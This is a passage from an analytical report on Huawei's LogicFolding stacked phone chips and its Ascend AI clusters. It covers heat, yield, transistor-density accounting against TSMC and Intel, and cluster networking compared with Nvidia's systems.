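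The core's power density, a figure from the July paper, barely improved because its footprint shrank almost as much as its power use. The signal processor's footprint shrank by 40%, a larger reduction than in its power use, so its heat became more concentrated. Huawei says it has fixed this in its next chip, the Kirin 2027, where the same block uses 47% less power than the flat version and has a lower power density.

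These comparisons hold the work constant, but people buy a faster chip partly to do more work. He Tingbo concedes that the folded NPU, graphics processor and core all exceed the old chip's power density at full speed. The formula suggests that the NPU then uses about a third more power than its predecessor while doing 2.4 times as much work. The folded chip therefore can't run much faster than the old one and also stay cooler.

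She also argues that spreading power over two layers lowers the watts per cubic millimetre, which she says determines how hot a transistor gets. This is not convincing, because heat has to leave through the surface of the chip, and a second layer does not add surface. A better argument is that the lower layer is only a few degrees warmer than the upper one, and that designers can put the hottest circuits where heat escapes most easily.

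The teardown supports her on placement. The arithmetic units are on the upper die and the memory is beneath, so the hottest circuits are nearer the outer surface and seldom lie on top of each other. The teardown also helps explain an apparent contradiction between the papers. In July Huawei said it avoided folding high-power circuits, but in September it presented the NPU, one of the hottest blocks, as its greatest success. Both statements can be true if most of what went underneath was the NPU's memory.

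Huawei has not published temperatures measured inside the chip under a long, heavy load. Geekerwan found that the phone kept up with Qualcomm's 2024 flagship chip in games while using clearly less power. This is good evidence that heat is under control in ordinary use.

### Yield

When a factory bonds whole wafers, it cannot choose which dies to pair. A good die that lands on a faulty one is lost. If flaws fall at random and are equally common on both wafers, the share of working pairs is

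yield = e^(−D × 2A)

where D is again the number of flaws per unit of area and A is the area of one die. A folded chip thus loses as many units to flaws as a flat chip with all the same silicon. With 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, a flat 140-square-millimetre die would yield 76%, and a pair of the new dies 62%. A factory that bonds dies one at a time can test them first and discard the bad ones. Huawei gave up that option to get more accurate alignment.

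The bonds can fail as well. If each of the 5 million signal bonds had a one-in-a-million chance of failing and there were no spares, fewer than 1% of chips would work. If every signal had two bonds and needed only one, nearly all chips would work. The July paper claims a yield near 100% "through intelligent redundancy". This appears in a list of figures for bonds and vias, so it probably means the yield of the connections alone. It can hardly mean the yield of finished chips, since Xu said in October that Huawei and its partners still had to improve yield.

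Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, which IT之家 takes as a possible sign of poor yield. Yield may be the reason, but phone companies often save their best chip for their best models anyway. Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's device business, has promised folded chips in more phones. If they reach mid-priced models within a year or two, yield and cost are probably acceptable.

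### Design software

Chip designers rely on software to place millions of gates and route the wires between them. Engineers can assign whole blocks to dies by hand when the connections between dies are sparse, but with millions of possible crossings, software has to choose a layer for each small group of gates while also calculating delay and heat. Xu said the tools, procedures and methods all had gaps when Huawei started.

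Checking the design is also harder, because some wafers have slightly faster transistors than others. The designer of a flat chip might check that every signal arrives on time on slow, typical and fast wafers. With two wafers there are nine combinations, and a path that crosses between the wafers has to work in all nine. This may be one reason Huawei adjusts clock skew after manufacture.

He Tingbo expects the fastest processor core to need another three to five years of work, because it depends on a single chain of steps that designers can't spread over more hardware. Software is probably a large part of why the first chip mostly puts memory, rather than more logic, under its logic. Memory is much easier to move because it has a regular layout and clear boundaries.

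### What a phone chip can show about AI chips

Until the Ascend 990 arrives around 2030, evidence about LogicFolding will come from phones, though some of it also applies to AI processors. The Kirin 9050 Pro shows that Huawei's suppliers can bond wafers at 1.5 micrometres in a product sold to the public. If He Tingbo's measurements are right, a folded AI circuit can also do much more work per watt. On the figures above, the NPU at full speed uses about 45% less energy per operation than its predecessor.

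But the NPU got much of that saving from extra silicon, which is more expensive in a data centre chip. A folded Ascend would need two large dies instead of one, so SMIC would have to process about twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. At 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, 20% of flat dies of 800 square millimetres would have no flaws, but only 4% of folded pairs would. Makers of AI chips can switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip, but in a folded chip a flaw in either layer could disable a core that spans both.

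Heat is the bigger difference. A phone chip that draws 5 watts over 120 square millimetres averages about 0.04 watts per square millimetre, compared with 0.9 for Nvidia's H100. The temperature difference between two layers grows with the heat that passes through them, so a gap of a few degrees in a phone could become serious in a server. A phone chip also runs hard in short bursts and can slow down when it gets warm, while owners of AI processors want to run them at full load all day.

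An AI processor would also test the part of the idea that Huawei has used least, stacking hot logic on hot logic, because its designers would soon run out of memory to move underneath. The Kirin 2027 should give an earlier indication. Huawei already has working samples with a 1-micrometre pitch and more than 100 million bonds, and Xu says every test so far has met expectations. For later chips, it plans to fold more blocks and use three or more layers. If teardowns of the Kirin 2027 find arithmetic units on both dies, and independent testers can run its NPU at full speed for half an hour, a folded Ascend will look much more plausible.

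## What Huawei's density figures compare

The best-known figure from Huawei's announcements is the transistor density it expects its high-end chips to reach in 2031, "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes" (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre). Fortune reported this as a plan to "start making 1.4-nanometer chips". TSMC plans to produce its own 1.4-nanometre process, A14, in 2028. Whether Huawei will be only three years behind depends on what it counts, and which area it divides by, to calculate density.

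### How to count transistors

Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits of equal height placed side by side in rows. Pairs of transistors run along each row, and each pair shares a gate, the electrode that switches them. Transistor density depends mainly on the cell height and the gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next.

Cells also need gaps between them. A NAND gate with two inputs, one of the simplest logic circuits, has four transistors in two pairs but takes up three gate pitches, because one pitch separates it from its neighbour. To allow for this, engineers compare manufacturing processes with the Bohr metric, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr:

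density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop / its area)

A flip-flop stores one bit in a register, and the weights represent a typical mix of the two kinds of circuit. The result is the density that a process allows in its logic cells, which is higher than the density of any whole chip made with it.

The average density of a finished chip is its number of transistors divided by the area of its die. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre, although the peak density of its 5-nanometre-class process is about 140 million or more. The average is lower because wiring, analog circuits and external connections take up space. Memory raises the average because its cells pack more tightly than logic, so two chips made on the same process can have quite different densities.

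The density of a stacked chip also depends on whether the transistor count is divided by the total area of silicon or only by the chip's footprint. Stacking two identical layers doubles the density per footprint without making any transistor smaller.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

The best independent evidence on the silicon that Huawei stacks comes from the June 2026 teardown by Ahmad and Wagner. They cut through the Kirin 9030 Pro, the last unstacked chip before LogicFolding, and a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7-nanometre process. By the Bohr metric, SMIC's N+3 process reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 reaches 107.7 million.

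Both processes have a gate pitch of 57 nanometres, so SMIC's 5% lead comes from its shorter cells, which are 228 nanometres high, compared with 240 for TSMC's. SMIC saves height by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, while TSMC's N6 places it off to one side. Both SMIC's cells and TSMC's dense N6 cells have two fins per transistor, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, and one gate pitch between cells.

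SMIC's N+3 is 38% less dense than the dense cell library of Intel's 18A, which puts that library at about 183 million transistors per square millimetre. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process six months before Ahmad and Wagner measured it, and called N+3 a key indicator of how close SMIC is to a true 5-nanometre equivalent. By the Bohr metric, N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5.

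The teardown showed that the finest wires in the Kirin repeat every 32.5 nanometres. Those in Intel's Panther Lake, a processor made on 18A, repeat every 36. This 10% difference is in the spacing of one layer of short wires inside the cells, though TechSoda reported it as a 10% higher transistor density. Intel can space these wires further apart because 18A delivers power from the back of the silicon, which leaves the front free for signals.

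### Quadruple patterning

SMIC cannot print lines 32.5 nanometres apart directly. A single DUV exposure can't do better than a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, so its lines repeat every 72 nanometres at best. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements fit a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning, which works like this:

- The lithography machine prints temporary lines 130 nanometres apart, well within its ability.
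- The factory coats them with a thin film and etches it away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines. Each has left two thin walls, so the walls repeat every 65 nanometres.
- The factory repeats the coating and etching, using the walls as the new lines. The second set of walls repeats every 32.5 nanometres.
- Further masks cut the pattern into separate pieces, and copper fills the trenches that the factory etches from it.

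One round of coating and etching would not have been enough, because it would only have halved 72 nanometres to 36. SMIC also uses quadruple patterning for the transistor fins, but the next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only one round. The fine wires on TSMC's N6, at about 40 nanometres, also need only one round, so TSMC gets nearly the same density from an easier pattern.

Each round adds errors. The edges of neighbouring lines come from different steps, so if a film is slightly too thick, some lines come out wider than others. In the Kirin, line widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nanometres. The finest trenches also narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above, and more of the lining that keeps copper from escaping collects there. That probably raises the wires' resistance, because the lining conducts worse than copper.

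### Why equal density didn't bring equal speed

The Bohr metric counts transistors but doesn't measure how fast they switch or how much voltage they need. Some ways of raising it make chips slower. For example, a transistor with two fins takes less space than one with three but drives less current. On N6, designers can use larger three-fin cells on the paths that limit clock speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin's logic, even in its fastest core.

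Matching N6 also means matching an old process. Current phone chips from Apple and Qualcomm use much newer ones, which run faster at the same voltage and leave room for more elaborate cores. In the teardown, Apple's M1 core from 2020 does 35% more work per clock cycle than the Kirin's fastest core and is 57% faster overall, so its higher clock contributes only about 16%. The newer M5 core does 60% more work per cycle and is 2.7 times as fast, so its clock contributes a factor of about 1.7. Core design thus explains most of Huawei's gap with the M1, while clock speed explains about half of its gap with the M5. This split is rough because an elaborate core also needs a good process.

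Higher density did help with graphics, where a chip can do many things at once. Moving from N+2 to N+3 helped Huawei shrink each graphics unit by about 28% and fit six instead of four, while the graphics block grew only about 10%. In one demanding test, graphics ran 70% faster. The processor cores gained less. One of the middle-sized cores does 17% more integer work per cycle, but its power use rose faster than its speed, so its efficiency at this work fell by 7%.

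### From 155 to 238

Huawei's own figures for the Kirin 9030 and the new Kirin 9050 Pro are 155 and 238 million transistors per square millimetre. In the July version of He Tingbo's paper, as ZeR0 translated it, the formula is

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

and the May version has the same one. With Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of the Kirin 9030, it gives

2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) = 154 million per mm²

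which is Huawei's 155, give or take rounding. For the older N+2 process, with a gate pitch of 63 nanometres and cells 252 high, it gives 126 million. That agrees with the figure for Huawei's 2023 and 2024 chips in King of Computer Media's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026). (The headline mistakes the distance between bonds for a process node, but the article's list of densities holds up where it can be checked.)

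The formula assumes a pair of working transistors at every gate pitch, with no gaps between cells. Ahmad and Wagner's Bohr densities come to about 1.47 transistors per gate pitch instead of 2, so Huawei's figures are about 36% higher for the same silicon. The consultant Wu Zihao made the same objection, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). He put the inflation at 35.7% and the new chip's density at 175 million instead of 238 million. Huawei published its formula, so it hasn't hidden anything, and the percentage rise from one Kirin to the next is the same under either method. But comparing the 238 million figure with another company's Bohr density is misleading.

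The second layer matters more. He Tingbo writes that both chips use the same process, and on that process one flat layer gives 154. The figure of 238 must therefore include transistors from both layers, divided by the area of one. The two dies are the same size, so each layer averages

238 / 2 = 119 million per mm²

That is 23% less than the flat chip's 155. By Huawei's own measure, its silicon became less dense, and only the density per unit of footprint rose.

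The printed formula can't produce 238, because it has no term for the number of layers. Two full layers of N+3 would give 308. If the lower die uses the older N+2, as the photographs reportedly suggest, the total would be 280. He Tingbo's paper doesn't explain why its figure is lower than both. Part of the shortfall may come from the area lost to vertical power connections, and part from circuits that Huawei did not fold.

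Her figures for the fastest core support the same conclusion. Its footprint shrank to 62.5% of the old core's, whereas a perfect fold would have halved it. If the core fills that footprint on both layers, it uses 25% more silicon than before, although TechSoda suggested that the smaller core would ease wafer requirements. In September He wrote that LogicFolding packs in more transistors "within roughly the same silicon area", which is true only of the footprint.

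These densities come from a formula rather than a count of transistors. He Tingbo gives the area utilization of Kirin designs as 68%, apparently the share of the space that cells fill, but her headline figures leave that factor out. With it, the flat chip's logic would have about 105 million transistors per square millimetre. The formula also ignores memory, which makes up most of the new chip's lower die. The largest cache in the Kirin 9030 stores 25.5 mebibits per square millimetre, or about 160 million transistors at six per bit. A die full of cache could therefore hold more transistors than the formula implies, and the new chip's true silicon density may have fallen by less than 23%, or not at all. A total transistor count from Huawei or a full teardown would show how much it fell, if it did.

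He Tingbo also says the jump in density to 238 matches the gain from the previous three years of shrinking. On Huawei's roadmap, density rose only 23% between 2023 and 2025, a pace that would give about 36% over three years. She is therefore either measuring from an older chip or overstating what the old method achieved.

### The 2031 target

At the May conference, Huawei projected more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026). The text of both versions of the paper gives a more cautious projection, in which density rises towards 400 million and beyond "from 2026 to 2035".

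Ahmad and Wagner restated the targets in Bohr units and got 215 million for 2030 and 295 million for 2031. These are Huawei's 292 million and 400 million divided by 1.36. The restated figures are still densities per footprint, so they correct for Huawei's formula but not for stacking. The table shows Huawei's figures and the Bohr equivalents in millions of transistors per square millimetre. Where Ahmad and Wagner give only one of the two, the other is calculated from the same ratio.

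| Process or chip | Layers | Huawei's formula | Bohr metric | Bohr metric, average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 1 | 126 | 93 | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 1 | 146 | 107.7 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | 1 | 155 | 113.4 | 113.4 |
| Intel 18A, dense library | 1 | About 248 | About 183 | About 183 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) | 2 | 238 | 175 | 88 |
| Huawei's target for 2030 | At least 2 | 292 | 215 | 108 at most |
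| Huawei's target for 2031 | At least 2 | 400 | 295 | 147 at most |
| AMD MI450X (2026) | 2 | About 625 | 460 | 230 |

Caixin reported that the Kirin 9050 Pro matches Intel's 18A in density. That is nearly right per unit of footprint area, but each of the chip's layers is less than half as dense as 18A.

The last row comes from Ahmad and Wagner, who applied Huawei's method to the MI450X, an AI processor from the American company AMD. The MI450X stacks a die made on TSMC's N2 process on top of one made on N3P. Adding the two densities gives 460 million per square millimetre, 56% more than Huawei's target and five years earlier. Huawei's unconverted figure of 400 is in different units, so comparing it with AMD's 460 understates the lead as 15%.

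The AMD figure is a theoretical maximum. In AMD's previous generation, the lower die handled cache and connections instead of calculation, but the lower die of Huawei's first folded chip is also mostly memory, so it would be odd to count that layer for Huawei and not for AMD.

The claim of equivalence to 1.4 nanometres seems fair on Huawei's terms. TSMC's N2 is about 15% denser than N3E, a close relative of N3P. Dividing AMD's 460 between the two layers in that proportion gives 246 for the N2 layer. TSMC says A14 is about 20% denser than N2, so it would reach about 295. That matches Huawei's target for 2031 almost exactly, though partly by luck, since TSMC's percentages are for whole chips. Huawei therefore hopes that two or more layers of its silicon in 2031 will hold as many transistors as one layer of TSMC's in 2028. By 2031 TSMC plans to be stacking A14 dies on each other, which by the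 same estimate gives about 590.

A 1.4-nanometre process would also provide more than density. Caixin quotes the analyst Zhang Binlei, who called LogicFolding an engineering breakthrough but warned against equating it with a true 1.4-nanometre process, because architecture can't remove the performance gap between manufacturing generations. Huawei's stacked transistors would still switch like any others made on the same SMIC process.

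### Where the extra density would come from

Huawei's targets rise 4 to 6% a year between 2026 and 2030, from 238 million to 252, 266, 277 and then 292 million. All are below the 308 million that two full layers of N+3 would give, so Huawei could meet them without a new process by filling more of the second layer.

The step to 400 in 2031 is a 37% rise in one year. Ahmad and Wagner think it implies a third layer, some use of EUV machines, or a very aggressive shrink with DUV. They also projected how far SMIC could shrink its transistors without EUV. SMIC has not announced either process they describe, so their numbers are estimates of what seems physically possible.

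They project that a process called N+4 would reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre by the Bohr metric, about the same as TSMC's N5. SMIC would cut the height of its cells from 228 to 198 nanometres by removing one of the five wiring tracks inside them, and reduce the gate pitch to 54 nanometres. At least one more wiring layer would then need quadruple patterning.

N+5 would reach 163.6 million, similar to Intel's faster but less dense 18A cells. To reach that density, SMIC would have to move power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, which means thinning the wafer and aligning new patterns with transistors on its other side. The finest wires on the front could then be spaced slightly farther apart, at about 34 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner doubt that the result could compete on cost.

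By Huawei's formula, two layers of N+4 come to 374 million and two layers of N+5 come to 444 million. Reaching 400 million with two layers would take a process denser than N+4 and almost no wasted space. Three layers would need only 133 million each, which N+3 already exceeds. Adding a third layer looks easier on paper, and it would raise the density per footprint without improving the transistors themselves.

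### What a smaller footprint buys and costs

A folded chip has a smaller footprint, which leaves more room in a phone for other parts and shortens the chip's wires. Folding also offers AI chips a way around the reticle limit, because the factory prints each layer separately. A reticle field of 858 square millimetres could hold 54% more transistors at 238 million per square millimetre than at 155 million. But more transistors would then share a die edge of the same length, which would worsen the shortage of data at the edge.

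By Huawei's figures, the Kirin 9050 Pro has room for about 32% more transistors than the Kirin 9030 Pro but uses 72% more silicon. A flat chip with the same number of transistors would use about 185 square millimetres of silicon, compared with the 9050 Pro's 241.

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 450 dies of the old chip or 525 of the new, smaller dies. Each new chip needs two dies, so one wafer's worth of silicon makes only about 260 chips. For the same number of phones, Huawei needs about 70% more wafers, before any losses to flaws. Caixin reported in June that the new chip's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's. If so, flaws do not add to the extra manufacturing cost, but bonding the two dies together still does.

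The trade is probably a good one for expensive phones, since buyers notice battery life and the chip is a small part of the price. It is harder to justify for AI processors because Huawei wants as many of them as SMIC can make. With a fixed supply of wafers, folding at the Kirin's density would give Huawei 23% fewer transistors in total, so each one would have to do about 30% more work to compensate. The Kirin's fastest core gained only 13% in clock speed, so the rest of the improvement in a folded AI chip would have to come from lower power use or less time spent waiting for data.

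## Connecting many weaker chips into one computer

Until folded AI processors arrive around 2030, Huawei's main way to offer more computing is to sell customers more Ascend chips and make them work together. Xu Zhijun told Sun in an interview, "You use five chips? I can use ten." In DeepTech's summary, Liao says good clusters and closely fitted software can offset the gap between one Ascend and one Nvidia chip.

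Liao's claim is more interesting if Huawei's design gets more work out of each chip than an ordinary cluster would, rather than just using more chips. The published measurements allow a rough check of this.

### How to split the work

A language model consists mostly of large matrices, and chips can share a matrix multiplication because each part of the result depends on only part of the input. Engineers split the work in several ways at once. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, worked out how much traffic each way causes when Huawei trains one of its own models:

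| Method | What each chip gets | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the matrices in each layer | 52.9% |
| Sequence parallelism | A stretch of the text | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts", sub-networks that each process only part of the text | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | Its own share of the training examples | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | 0.1% |

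Chips that split a matrix between them have to merge their partial results layer after layer, thousands of times in each round of training, while chips that train on different examples exchange results only at the end of the round. About 97% of the traffic therefore comes from the first two methods, which engineers can usually confine to groups of neighbouring chips. Tensor parallelism typically involves 8 to 64 chips. A cluster needs very fast links within such a group, but much slower links are enough across the building.

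### Why ten chips do less than ten times the work

The time for one round of work is roughly

time = calculation / number of chips + communication + waiting for the slowest chip

Only the first term shrinks as the cluster grows. If a share s of the work cannot be split, N chips speed it up by

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how the work that can't be split among chips limits the gain from adding more of them. If that share is just 0.1%, 384 chips do the work of 278, and 8,192 chips do the work of 891. AI engineers partly get around this limit by giving a bigger cluster more text to process at once, so that the work grows with the number of chips. That raises total output, but it doesn't give any one user a faster answer.

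Adding chips also increases the time lost to waiting. If each chip runs late once in 10,000 rounds and all the others have to wait for it, a group of 72 chips loses time in 0.7% of rounds, a group of 384 in 4%, and a group of 8,192 in 56%. A company with weaker chips needs more of them to reach the same total computing power, so it runs into these problems earlier.

### Unified Bus

In a conventional AI cluster, data travels over PCI Express between the general-purpose processor (CPU) and the AI chips, NVLink between Nvidia's AI chips, and Ethernet or InfiniBand between servers. At each change of protocol, the hardware or software has to repackage the data, which takes time. Huawei's Unified Bus replaces these protocols with one, and a chip can read and write memory elsewhere in the machine almost as if it were its own.

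He puts the delay of such a remote access at about 100 nanoseconds, roughly 500 times less than with TCP/IP, the ordinary internet protocols. This comparison favors Huawei, because AI clusters already use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead of TCP/IP for urgent traffic. RDMA takes a few microseconds, so the realistic gain is more like 20 to 50 times.

He Tingbo's figure of 100 nanoseconds also cannot hold across a large machine. Light in glass fibre takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre. Huawei's planned 8,192-chip computer would cover 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*, so light alone would take over 200 nanoseconds from corner to corner. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) gives a round trip of 3 microseconds for a smaller version that Huawei exhibited in July 2026. He Tingbo's figure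 is plausible within a rack, the scale at which she says the system comes close to being a single machine.

#### Light instead of copper

At the speeds AI chips now need, a copper cable works over only a metre or two. Nvidia stays within that distance by packing 72 chips into one rack. Huawei wanted many more chips in one group, so it had to send data between racks as light, through optical modules, which are expensive and fail more often than copper.

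Huawei's newer solution is Hi-ONE, an optical module that sits about 5 centimetres from the processor's package. Previously, the electrical signal had to travel about a metre. Each module carries 8 terabits per second and reaches 100 metres. Ordinary modules often contain a processor that cleans up the signal. Huawei left this processor out to save power and designed Unified Bus to tolerate the extra errors.

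In September 2026 Huawei presented a 4,096-chip computer built around Hi-ONE and the company's next processor, the Ascend 960. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that 5,500 of the new modules replace 40,000 conventional ones and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 14 watts for each conventional module replaced, nearly all the power a typical one uses, so the figure looks optimistic unless it includes cooling.

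### CloudMatrix384

The best evidence on how well Huawei's approach works comes from CloudMatrix384, a machine with older optics. It joins 384 Ascend 910C processors and 192 CPUs through Unified Bus. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine in detail, and Liao is one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

The machine has 48 servers with eight AI chips each. Switches inside every server connect to a second tier of switches in separate racks. Each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, one per server, which explains the total of 384 AI chips. The network has enough capacity for all the chips to send at full speed at once. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and data takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive.

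The team ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the chips. It measured how many tokens (word fragments) per second each chip could read from prompts and how many it could generate. It then compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, which has slower links.

| Task | System | Tokens per second per chip | Per teraflop of peak compute |
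|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 3.76 |
| Reading | H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 3.18 |
| Reading | H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 |
| Generating | CloudMatrix384 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Generating | H100, SGLang software | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Generating | H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| Generating | H800, DeepSeek's live service | 1,850 | 0.93 |

(A teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop. The paper's abstract gives a higher reading speed, 6,688 tokens per second, but that is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load.)

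In the controlled tests, each Ascend did 72 to 90% of the work of an Nvidia chip from 2022 or its Chinese variant, which is impressive for a chip made without access to TSMC's newer processes. Per unit of peak compute, the Ascend did between 5% less and 18% more work than the Nvidia chips when reading input, and 10 to 17% more when generating output.

The Ascend's advantage in generating tokens is partly misleading, because that task depends more on memory bandwidth than on compute. The Ascend has a memory bandwidth of about 3.2 terabytes per second, nearly as much as the H100's 3.35. In the tests, it generated 6 to 13% fewer tokens per unit of bandwidth than Nvidia's chips did.

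Huawei's design lets weak chips work about as efficiently as stronger ones in an ordinary cluster, which is hard to do with hundreds of chips. But it raises each chip's performance at most a fifth above what its specifications would predict, so Huawei still needs about three times as many chips when each is a third as fast.

#### What the network contributed

The CloudMatrix384 network itself was faster than the H800 cluster's. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of its main layers, and for every token the system must send data to the right experts and collect their outputs. With the work spread over 256 participants, sending took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 194 on the H800 cluster, while collecting took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 360 on the H800 cluster.

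Programmers can reduce the time chips spend waiting for data by having them calculate one batch while they exchange data for another. This raised generation speed by up to 9% on CloudMatrix384, compared with the 35% SGLang's developers reported on H100 clusters, because Huawei's chips spent less time waiting to begin with.

But the H100 and H800 clusters have fast links only within servers of eight chips. The paper doesn't compare CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which was on sale by 2025 and has fast links between 72 newer chips. Huawei's lead in communication would probably be much smaller against that system.

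The tests also show that a chip generates fewer tokens in total when it has to respond to each user faster. When each user waits up to 50 milliseconds per token, a chip generates 1,943 tokens a second in total. Cutting the wait to 15 milliseconds reduces the total to 538, because the chip can serve only eight requests at a time instead of 96. Nvidia's chips face the same trade-off, but a faster chip can serve more requests at once within the same time limit.

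Zuhair reports in *Huawei Executive Says Chip Process Isn’t Key to Scaling Compute Capabilities* that Zhang Ping'an, then head of Huawei's cloud business, also made the much bigger claim that its service ran three times as efficiently as Nvidia's H20. Nvidia drastically cut the H20's computing power to satisfy US export rules, so beating it is weak evidence that Huawei can match Nvidia's best chips.

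### Liao's cheaper network

The network in CloudMatrix384 is expensive, and a larger version would need a third tier of switches. UB-Mesh is Liao's proposal for building larger systems without paying for full-speed links between every pair of chips.

A UB-Mesh rack holds 64 chips on eight boards of eight. Each chip connects directly to the seven others on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards, so it can reach any chip in the rack in at most two steps. This layout takes 448 connections, compared with 2,016 if every pair were linked directly. Sixteen racks connect in a similar grid to make a "pod" of 1,024 chips, and switches join up to eight pods. By the paper's estimate, 94% of the cables are short enough to be copper.

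Liao's team compared this with a Clos network, in which tiers of switches give every chip full-speed access to every other. In simulations of 8,192 chips, the layout inside the rack reached 93 to 96% of the Clos network's training speed. It needed 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, and the team calculated that it would deliver twice as much performance for the money.

These results come from Huawei's own simulator, which its engineers had calibrated against prototype hardware. The baseline is also very expensive, because the network accounts for two-thirds of its cost. UB-Mesh costs only about 15% less to buy than the cheapest alternative in the same paper.

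The traffic pattern could be a bigger problem. UB-Mesh suits models whose traffic stays mostly between neighbouring chips, and the models in the simulations had no more than 32 experts. A model with 256 experts spreads its data much more widely. Liao's team described ways to route such traffic along several paths at once but did not test them on a model with that many experts.

Huawei seems to have adopted much of the UB-Mesh design. The Atlas 950 it exhibited in July has 16 racks of 64 AI chips, with electrical links inside each rack, as a UB-Mesh pod does. The links between racks are optical.

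### Huawei's machines against Nvidia's racks

Comparisons usually start with Huawei's CloudMatrix384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025) gives the main figures. The compute and memory figures are manufacturers' specifications, the power figures are estimates, and the rows marked "calculated" are derived from the others. None of the figures comes from running the same job on both machines.

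| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Peak 16-bit compute | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 times |
| Compute per chip (calculated) | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.3 times |
| HBM capacity | About 49 TB | About 14 TB | 3.6 times |
| HBM bandwidth | About 1,200 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 times |
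| Compute per kilowatt (calculated) | 0.54 petaflops | 1.24 petaflops | 0.43 times |

Huawei's machine beats Nvidia's GB200 system on every total, but its power efficiency is lower by a factor of 2.3. The subtitle of *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the factor as 2.6, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports 2.3 from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis. Bandwidth per kilowatt is a better guide for generating text, and on that measure Huawei's machine trails by a factor of about 1.8.

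The comparison is also between 16 racks and one NVL72 rack. A customer can buy and connect several NVL72 racks, so the higher total matters only for work that needs more than 72 chips in one fast group.

By late 2026 both companies had newer systems. Nvidia's new rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it previously called NVL144 because each of the 72 packages contains two compute dies. Huawei has exhibited the Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips and says it can be expanded to 8,192. The table below combines 陶's figures with the two companies' published specifications and press reports of Nvidia's rack power. Some figures are ranges because Huawei sells two versions of the chip with different memory.

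| | Atlas 950 as exhibited | Atlas 950 at full size | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1,024 | 8,192 | 72 |
| Compute racks | 16 | 128 | 1 |
| Peak 8-bit compute | 1 exaflop | 8 exaflops | About 1.2 exaflops |
| Peak 4-bit compute | 2 exaflops | 16 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| HBM capacity | 131–147 TB (calculated) | About 1,150 TB | About 21 TB |
| HBM bandwidth (calculated) | 1,600–4,100 TB/s | Up to 33,000 TB/s | About 1,600 TB/s |
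| Power | Not published | Not published | About 190–230 kW, reported |

An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, so one Nvidia rack has more peak compute than the 16 racks Huawei exhibited. Huawei's system still has much more memory, which helps with very large models and long conversations. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) describes the 1,024-chip machine in its headline as several times faster than NVL144. That is wrong for this machine but right for the 8,192-chip version, for which Huawei claimed 6.7 times NVL144's computing power.

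Huawei hasn't published the Atlas 950's power consumption, so its efficiency can only be estimated. If it uses as much power per chip as CloudMatrix384, including network and cooling, the exhibited machine draws about 1.5 megawatts and delivers 0.7 petaflops of 8-bit compute per kilowatt. Nvidia's rack delivers 5 to 6, roughly eight times as much. The new Ascend may well use less power than the old one, but even if it uses half as much, Nvidia's rack is still about four times as efficient. Nvidia's advantage was 2.3 times in 2025, so the gap appears to be widening.

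According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. The peak figures for 4-bit compute suggest only three or four times. Nvidia probably chose a workload that suits its new rack, but even a threefold gain is a faster improvement than any on Huawei's roadmap.

### The Ascend roadmap

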